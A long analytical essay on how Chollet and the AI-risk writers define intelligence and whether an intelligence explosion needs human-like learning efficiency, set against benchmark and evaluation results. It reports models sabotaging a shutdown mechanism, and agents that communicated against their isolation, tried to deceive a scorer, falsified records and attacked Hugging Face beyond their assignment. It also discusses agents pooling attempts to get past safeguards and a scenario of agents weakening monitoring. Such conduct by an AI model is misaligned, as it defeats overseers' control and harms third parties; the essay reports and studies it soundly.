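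Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, so reinvestment soon achieves almost nothing. In a "combustion", AI speeds up the economy gradually. In an "explosion", one AI improves so fast that no one else can keep up. He bases part of his case for an explosion on human evolution. The change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the change that produced *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence apparently didn't require exponentially more evolution. He admits this is "incredibly oversimplified". He also points out that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could.

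None of this relies on Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. He warns that he devised that definition for other purposes and that it might not suit this question. He also criticizes a definition under which a machine improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity increases. Under that definition, one can prove that an isolated, deterministic machine improves extremely slowly, but the proof doesn't rule out the machine inventing powerful technology.

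### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017, two years before his definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, as he would again in 2019. He wrote that human brains are specialized in being human, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought that using it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

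Yudkowsky replied that some methods are still more general than others in a world with patterns. A program that always gives a coin a 73% chance of landing heads is right only for coins with that bias, whereas Laplace's rule of succession can learn the bias of any coin. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2), which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. But if the coin repeats heads, tails, tails forever, the rule's estimate only approaches one third, while a person will notice the pattern and predict each toss.

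Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". Chollet meant all possible problems, while Yudkowsky meant the broad range of problems that the real world presents. The remaining question, a factual one, is how much experience a mind needs before it can handle an unfamiliar problem. Yudkowsky asked why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body. Chollet's later definition of intelligence measures this learning efficiency, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had an estimate of it for AI research.

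Chollet argued that the environment limits what intelligence can achieve. He observed that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain correspondingly exceptional power, and that a clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in today's world, would probably achieve no more than a clever person.

Yudkowsky's answer was that all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so we can learn little from his career about what such a brain could do. By similar reasoning, one could conclude that no human can walk on the Moon because the smartest chimpanzees failed to build rockets. This is a good objection to Chollet's inference, but it doesn't establish how much a far better brain could achieve, which is a factual question that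 no definition of intelligence will settle.

Chollet thought that most of what we call human intelligence lies in civilization, in the books, tools and other people that help us solve problems. No single person could build a superhuman AI, so he expected that no single AI could build a better one. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems with the help of technology.

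Whether one machine could do without civilization's help is a factual question, even though where intelligence resides is a matter of definition. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, as evidence that it could. The program began with no human games and within three days played far better than any person, although people had been accumulating knowledge of the game for generations. He also recalled that Kasparov once won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated online under four chess masters.

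The Go example is less convincing for AI research. AlphaGo Zero could play any number of games against itself and always find out which side had won, whereas an AI researcher may have to train a large model to test one idea. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can replace accumulated human knowledge when experience is easy to get, but not that it can do so when each trial takes a lot of time and computation.

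**Chollet argues that self-improving systems progress roughly linearly.** Science helps scientists do more science, but he thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century. In the AI Podcast interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he treats the growing number of published papers as a sign of the resources science consumes, not of its progress. He expects that when one part of a system improves, another will become the bottleneck.

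Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science. He blamed human institutions and the need to educate each new person from scratch, and did not expect either problem to affect a single AI. He disputed the general claim by citing the exponential growth of the world economy, in which people keep finding ways around shortages. He also rejected Chollet's statement, quoted in the MIRI reply, that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. He suggested that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be fifty times faster, because they would still have to wait for computers. The fifty was a guess, but in this example progress accelerates dramatically despite a serious bottleneck.

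Chollet's 2019 definition does not strengthen his case against an intelligence explosion. It allows for machines that learn more efficiently than people, and for such machines to design better ones. Of the claims in his essay, only those about bottlenecks would rule out an explosion if true, and they would apply under any definition of intelligence.

### One AI against the economy

Hanson had debated the same question with Yudkowsky in 2008. He objected to the idea that one AI could get far ahead of everyone else by improving itself, though he didn't deny that AI could cause very fast growth. In earlier work he had predicted that the economy might come to double in between a month and a year. According to Yudkowsky's later summary, which Hanson had not confirmed, Hanson thought that even a human-level AI would contribute only a tiny fraction of the world's progress in computer science, so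 for some time AI would improve mainly through the work of the whole economy.

This objection concerns who benefits from an acceleration. If thousands of companies sell one another improvements, growth could be extremely fast without giving any single AI control. Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI whose own improvements outpace everything it could buy or copy from others. An AI that learned efficiently might be better able to do this, since it would need less data and experience from the rest of the economy.

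### Would the growth last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) challenges the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. He is willing to grant that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt.

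An intelligence explosion could slow down because good ideas become harder to find. Economists estimate that it took eighteen times as much research effort to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip in 2014 as in 1971. Bottlenecks could also limit the speed of progress. If nine tenths of a program's running time were eliminated, the remaining tenth would still limit the program to running ten times faster. Physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy, will eventually slow progress too.

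Thorstad's remaining reason is that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. But whether gains are linear depends partly on the scale used to measure them. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If every doubling of computing power added 100 points, a program's rating would rise linearly with each doubling, but its odds against a fixed opponent would grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 each time. Thorstad could fairly reply that someone would still have to show which scale, if either, tracks the ability to design AI.

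Thorstad makes a related criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing helped invent the computer while an average person invented nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the start of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The example also equates intelligence with design ability, although some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him and much worse at designing computers.

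Bostrom's model gets faster growth by assuming that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. The rate of improvement is the design effort divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If difficulty also falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*², which corresponds to an *r* of 2 in the earlier equation. Bostrom supported the assumption of falling difficulty with an example based on the steady doubling of computer hardware, supposing that research effort had been roughly constant. The eighteen-fold rise in effort suggests that improvements became harder to make.

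In a footnote, Thorstad suggests measuring the supposed growth in intelligence with Chollet's definition. An explosion of learning efficiency would run into a limit, because no learner can extract more information from an observation than it contains. If a lock has 1,000 equally likely codes and each attempt reveals only whether that code is right, even an ideal learner will need about 500 attempts on average. A machine could keep getting faster or acquiring more skills long after it had stopped getting better at learning from each attempt.

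Thorstad's criticisms are strongest against the claim that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude. He accepts that AI may go somewhat beyond current knowledge despite diminishing returns. Even a short burst of growth could matter if it produced a system that people couldn't control. He also notes that some writers now argue for existential risk without an intelligence explosion. They have to explain how AI would gain control when people had more time to respond and other AI projects had more time to compete.

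### Are the problems of AI research new?

Some AI research produces results that are easy to score. For example, a system trying to make a program run faster without changing its output can make a change, measure the result and try again thousands of times. Developers can also train it on many similar problems beforehand. With so many attempts and this training, it doesn't need to learn efficiently. Other research depends on ideas that people can test only by training an expensive model, or on judging which of many possible experiments is worth running.

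Learning inefficiently costs more when each experiment costs more. Suppose a person needs ten experiments to get a new idea working and a machine needs 1,000. At $100 an experiment, the machine spends $100,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. At $1 million an experiment, it spends $1 billion, while the person spends $10 million.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. They cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its models. If experiments use that much of the computing, a researcher who learns more from each one is valuable.

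AI could also speed up one part of the work until another part limited further progress. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use one unit of computing. If AI cuts the first to a thousandth of a unit but can't improve the second, the total falls only by about half, from 2 units to 1.001. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". If improving the second process required an idea unlike anything in the AI's training, the missing ability could be efficient learning.

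But developers can also deal with new problems by training each generation of AI on the discoveries of the last, and human researchers can supply ideas that the machines can't. This takes longer than using each discovery immediately, so inefficient learning may lengthen each round of improvement without necessarily stopping the growth, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor.

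An AI system whose skill came from extensive training could discover how to make AI learn efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems that do research might make measurable progress on algorithms but remain less effective at the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. They also consider it possible that such a system, while trying to improve its scores, would find an algorithm that learns from far less data. Early rounds of self-improvement would then produce efficient learning, which could speed up later rounds.

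### Evidence from 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress had begun to accelerate by itself, that is, whether it would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. Their basic condition is that *r* is greater than 1, as in the earlier equation. Fully automating AI research would not be enough to cause this acceleration if new ideas became harder to find too quickly.

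They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to this score. They also assume that each further doubling takes twice as much research effort to achieve at the same pace. To maintain that pace, a 4.5-point gain must therefore make AI useful enough to double the research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

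Cunningham and colleagues based the actual figure on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude, the company's AI model, made them four times as productive. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, this is about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only the productivity of people's work, which is just one of the inputs to research. On this estimate, AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

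But the 9% is an average, and they believe the return has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the return there would have been more than 17% per point, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the whole period than about its end.

The other figures they cite from AI companies are also self-reported, and most measure activity:

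- Anthropic reported that the amount of code its engineers added each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Anthropic compared human researchers with Claude at making decisions in AI research. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

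More code does not necessarily mean more progress, for the reason Chollet gave about scientific papers. OpenAI's figure measures how heavily it relied on AI, but not what it gained from doing so. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant because it tests judgment, though choosing well between possible next steps is easier than having a new idea.

The companies' reports on Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also fit the distinction between experience that is easy to get and experience that is hard to get. The models generally outperformed people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems. An optimization problem usually provides a score after each attempt, while someone debugging a complicated system may first have to work out what to measure.

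Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely, in the near term, to accelerate in a narrow range of abilities than in all of them. Software, mathematics and games are the most likely areas because a computer can check the results. The resulting machines could be far better than people at designing AI, which, by Good's argument, is enough to start an intelligence explosion. They might still need a great deal of experience to learn how to run a factory or outwit people trying to stop them.

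## Did dangerous abilities wait for human-like learning efficiency?

If AI could become dangerous only by learning new things as efficiently as people do, models that scored near zero on tests of such learning should have had no worrying abilities. Several leading models of 2025 and early 2026 scored near zero on the newest of Chollet's ARC tests, and researchers measured their other abilities in the same months. The comparison is most informative when both results come from the same model.

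### A poor puzzle-solver that resisted shutdown

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of Chollet's grid puzzles. That year Palisade Research, a non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that o3 often sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. The model was partway through a series of maths problems when it learned that requesting the next one would trigger the shutdown. It sometimes interfered even when the researchers had told it to let the shutdown happen. A later paper on this work, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports that in more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models, several models from different companies sometimes did the same.

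Omohundro expected his chess robot to resist being shut down. A model can learn this idea from text, so it isn't surprising that one resisted shutdown while failing nearly all of Chollet's puzzles.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team doubted that the behaviour showed a drive to survive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team describes a similar experiment with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no advance warning, the model accepted the shutdown immediately in 7% of 1,000 episodes, although the team counted even an attempt to save its work first as a failure. When the team told it beforehand that it must comply, it did so in 84% of episodes. When told that complying took priority over everything else, it complied every time, even when the team added that it would be wiped and replaced. With the same wording, o3 also complied in all of more than 500 trials.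 The team concluded that the original instructions were ambiguous, because the user had asked for both the maths and the shutdown.

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but did not end it. The DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording, agreed that it worked less well than their own, and took this as further evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on phrasing. Gemini's written reasoning also often expressed a suspicion that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

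A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that instrumental convergence never required a drive to survive. A model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is doing what the thesis predicts, and it may still have reasoned that way even if a clear order makes it comply. Someone else replied that the model may have resisted only to finish its task, with no general tendency to preserve itself. The objection is right about the thesis, but the risk argument also depends on an agent that keeps pursuing its goal after people clearly tell it to stop, and the models in DeepMind's tests gave up their goals.

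### Failing at new games, succeeding at hacking

The contrast was sharper in the spring of 2026. ARC-AGI-3, the version with small games and no instructions, came out in March. Members of the public had solved every game. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, which was revised to 0.50% the next month.

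A score that low means almost complete failure. *Schema* (2026), a paper that tests its own method on the games, explains that the second level of a game counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The 25 public games have about seven levels each. In a seven-level game, a player who completes only the first level, using as many actions as the human baseline, scores 1/28, or 3.6%. A player who did this in one game out of seven and completed nothing in the others would average 0.5%.

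In the same month METR, which measures how well AI systems can work on their own, estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a "50% time horizon" of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert as long as its time horizon. It doesn't mean the model works for 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of these tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them, which also makes such tasks convenient for training. METR has found that AI agents do worse when tasks are messier.

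The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company's network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

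Mythos Preview was not among the models in The Decoder's March list, so it can be matched to the ARC scores only by date. Opus 4.6 scored about half a percent on the games and completed half the steps of the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a stronger case. It scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* also puts it below 1%. Yet Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports an observation that GPT-5.5 is on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests.

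Sceptics made that observation to argue that the danger was exaggerated, because the release of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. AISI's simulation was also easier than many real attacks, because the network had no active defenders and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. It concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems.

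Still, even an attack on a small, badly defended company can do real harm, and models carried one out in simulation while scoring under 1% on the games. This counts against the claim that every dangerous ability requires human-like learning efficiency. Developers may find it unusually easy to train models in cybersecurity, because there is a lot of text about it and a computer can check whether an attempt worked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that a system can surpass an educated adult at knowledge-based tasks and still do very badly at the kind of new problem in Chollet's tests.

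But the models must have learned something while doing these tasks. An attacker has to find out which machines are on a network and adjust the plan. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. A near-zero score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that a model failed at games whose designers had tried to make them unlike anything it knew, not that it can't learn anything new.

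### From half a percent to the human level

The gap soon closed. The dates below are in 2026, and the last column gives results for models that could use their provider's own features for remembering earlier work.

| Reported | Model | ARC Prize's standard setup | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
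| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on that year's competition.

GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The added memory made a large difference, and *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set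 to "none". TNW also corrected a comparison it had published between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses built for the test but accepts general settings available to every customer. The higher score is also more relevant to danger, because anyone using a model for serious work would let it retain information about what it was doing.

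The scores from the spring may have been too low, because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled when a model that had solved longstanding problems in mathematics did so badly at the games. The rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, not threefold, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. If keeping its reasoning had also tripled GPT-5.5's score, that score would still have been only about 1.3%. The harness probably exaggerated the gap between learning and hacking but is unlikely to have created it.

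ARC Prize counts actions to measure how much experience a player needed. In January, Chollet and colleagues had hoped that this measure would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI. With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The designers found that leading models mostly either failed to understand a game or played it in about as few actions as a person. They had expected AI systems to solve games while exploring much more than people do.

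Astra uses experience efficiently, but it costs more to run than human players cost to hire. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. The efficiency measure also gives little information about Astra's priors.

Some of Opus 5's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 may come from preparation for this kind of game, since Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this improvement with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game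 that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't establish what data Anthropic used.

A problem that has little to do with learning could also explain the low scores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) is subtitled "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". If that is right, the early models may have failed partly because they couldn't turn a grid of numbers into a picture of the game. The Decoder had drawn the opposite conclusion in March, because a hand-built harness helped Opus 4.6 with one game but not with another. But that result doesn't rule out a perception problem, since a harness made for one game might also help the model see that game.

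Small, specialised systems are further evidence that the tests are only a proxy for learning efficiency. In the public competition, entries had to run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. Faisal reports that the winner on ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, although Astra was tested on a different set of secret games. On ARC-AGI-2, a model with 76 million parameters reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, about twelve times o3's score, again on different puzzles. Such systems seem unlikely to be more dangerous than o3. Their builders knew what kind of problem the tests would contain, and a high score gives little reason to think that the system could learn to attack a network.

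Hacking ability was rising at the same time. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Once leading models were good at both hacking and the games, nobody could tell from their abilities which depended on which. The useful evidence therefore comes from a few months in early 2026, when models were already good at hacking but still scored close to zero on the games.

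### The attack on Hugging Face

The tests so far took place in settings that researchers designed, but in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without anyone asking them to. OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had done. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

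OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on cybersecurity exercises and meant them to work in isolation. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible exercises, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They soon had a general method of producing the right answers without doing the exercises. But they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had got each answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. Some agents also falsified small parts of the records of their actions.

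The investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, and they acknowledge that this analysis was often unreliable. They looked almost entirely at the period from July 7 to July 13.

The attack can't be matched neatly with an ARC score. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from an internal OpenAI model that the report doesn't identify further. Sol scored 7.8% or 38.3%, depending on the harness, which is neither near zero nor at the human level.

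The agents' cooperation matters more for the question of efficiency. The slow learner in the earlier example needed a thousand attempts at a new safeguard and got only three. If 1,200 such agents each make one attempt and share what they find, they have their thousand attempts before any agent has failed twice. The overseers could prevent this by counting all the attempts together, but only if they knew the agents were communicating. In July, some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others. None of the agents had to learn more efficiently, because the group had more experience to learn from.

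The attack is closer to what the founding texts described than the shutdown tests were. The agents sought information and access to other people's computers in order to pass the exercises by any means, a goal their developer had not intended. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that compared with cheating by AI six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. She thinks such an operation could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually gain control of the company.

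Cotra's figure is a personal impression, and she presents her view as her own, not METR's. The agents did not take control of OpenAI, and the attack wound down after many of their runs had ended. According to Greenblatt, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Cotra agrees that they weren't trying very hard to be stealthy, but thinks they easily could have if they had been concerned about human investigators. Hiding from investigators would have been a different kind of problem, because investigators can change their methods once they suspect something. The agents were trying to fool software that, as far as METR could tell, didn't perform the check they were worried about.

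## Do the two sides disagree about what intelligence is?

In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 was one of the best models at hacking but scored under 1% on Chollet's games. It is quite intelligent by Bostrom's definition and hardly intelligent by Chollet's. Bostrom and Chollet could still agree about every test result and disagree only about what the word "intelligent" means.

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), describes a way to tell whether a dispute is verbal, which roughly means that it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind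 it. Once people distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

Chalmers tests whether a dispute is only about words by banning the disputed word and looking for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about, and that was part of their original dispute. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was probably only about words, unless the banned word is so basic that nothing can replace it. When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with a separate term for each definition. The result depends on who is arguing, so the test has to use what each side believes now.

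### How the risk writers restated their definition

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo defined intelligence as performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks, much as Legg and Hutter had. But he distinguished two ways to achieve it. In the task-based approach, developers train a system for each task separately. In the generalization-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no specific training by drawing on experience from other tasks. He expected the second approach to matter most for jobs such as running a company, where there is too little data to train on the job itself. Ngo therefore kept the older definition but treated skill-acquisition efficiency, which Chollet equates with intelligence, as an important cause of broad skill. He also treated whether a system pursues goals as a separate question from how intelligent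 it is.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI divide intelligence into prediction and steering in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have little in common inside, but both turn another kind of energy into motion. Similarly, anything that predicts and steers does the work of intelligence, at least in some domain. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate.

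Yudkowsky and Soares separate prediction from steering because predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose a system assigns an 80% probability to the sky being blue. If its score is the probability it reported for whatever turns out to be true, its expected score is 0.8 if it reports 100% for blue, but only 0.68 if it reports 80% for blue and 20% for not blue. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, reporting its actual estimate gives the highest expected score. Good predictors with the same information therefore tend to agree, but good steerers can pursue different outcomes, as two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war do. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

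The new definition doesn't account for the resources used to get a result, although Yudkowsky included "efficient" in his 2008 definition. In a recent LessWrong discussion, one participant remembered even the 2008 definition as just "cross-domain optimization", and another pointed out the missing word. Without "efficient", Yudkowsky's definition is closer to Bostrom's and further from Chollet's.

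Given a hand-written chess program, Chollet would credit the programmers, as he did with Deep Blue, while Yudkowsky and Soares would call the program itself intelligent in one narrow domain. Without the word "intelligence", both sides expect the program to win at chess and be useless at everything else, so the dispute here is verbal. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't mind other people defining the word differently.

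### "Intelligence can be increased without limit"

Taken literally, the claim that intelligence has no upper limit fails under all four definitions. No agent can have more universal intelligence than AIXI. An agent's optimization power on a given problem reaches its maximum when it achieves the best possible outcome, and an instrumentally rational agent can't do better than the best available plan. Skill-acquisition efficiency is also limited, because each observation contains a limited amount of information.

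The risk argument depends only on machines getting far beyond people before they reach a limit. One way to say this without the disputed word "intelligence" is that AI systems will soon make other AI systems much better at AI research. Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2017, largely over bottlenecks.

In June 2024, on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*, Chollet gave two further reasons for doubt. He said a large language model could only recombine programs from its training data, and couldn't even solve an ARC puzzle that a four-year-old could. He also argued that people are already good at coming up with ideas for AI, and that testing them takes most of the resources. He cited neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs for a neural network. Despite enormous amounts of computing, he said, it had not produced a single design that researchers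 widely use.

His first reason now looks weaker, because GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of ARC Prize's much newer games in September 2026 when it could use its provider's memory features. His point about testing is stronger, because OpenAI used so much of its research computing for experiments. But a few minutes after telling Carroll that AI was not short of ideas, Chollet said that the field was stuck and needed new ones. If the right ideas are scarce, a machine that could supply them would be valuable even if testing remained expensive.

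The claim also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can be increased. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that general intelligence is not a unified capacity, and that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities with surprising failures. If so, a machine could become far better at designing AI while remaining poor at something else it would need to gain power.

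### "Greater intelligence brings greater power"

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in the real world, a more intelligent system is almost by definition more powerful, other things being equal. This is less obvious if the definition includes efficiency, because a very efficient machine can also be very small. If intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, the claim can easily be false. A system might learn very well but run too slowly to be useful, have no way to affect anything, or pursue no goal.

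Chollet similarly holds that intelligence does not give a system goals, values or autonomy. He described it to Carroll as a "pathfinding ability", and in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), he added that it shows the way "once you set a goal". In his view, anyone who wanted a threatening machine would have to add goals, values and autonomy, and would be engineering the danger "very deliberately". He thinks such a machine would become dangerous even before it was intelligent. According to the description of another podcast interview, MLST's *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024), he regards intelligence as a tool and thinks what matters is how people use it.

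Chollet takes seriously the risk that people will use advanced AI for harmful purposes. He compared AI to an efficient source of energy, which people could use for clean power or for a bomb. But he rejects the idea that AI would compete with humanity, and considers it fairly pointless to plan for the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone knows what it looks like.

Chollet and Bostrom agree that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goal. Bostrom infers that a superintelligent machine could have almost any goal, and Chollet infers that it need not have one of its own. Both inferences could be correct. The two men disagree about whether people could create a dangerous agent without setting out to build one, which is a different question from what intelligence is.

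Part of this disagreement is about what developers will choose to do. Chollet asked why anyone would want to give very capable machines autonomous goals. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio points to a huge commercial incentive, because an AI has to plan and carry out longer tasks to replace people in some jobs.

Chollet's own work also encourages research on agents. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reported that the benchmark would test whether a model could set and pursue goals independently. Chollet called for tests of how well AI systems explore unfamiliar environments in the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025). ARC-AGI-3's released games supply the final goal, but they reward a system for working out intermediate goals and acting without guidance, which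 a dangerous agent would also have to do.

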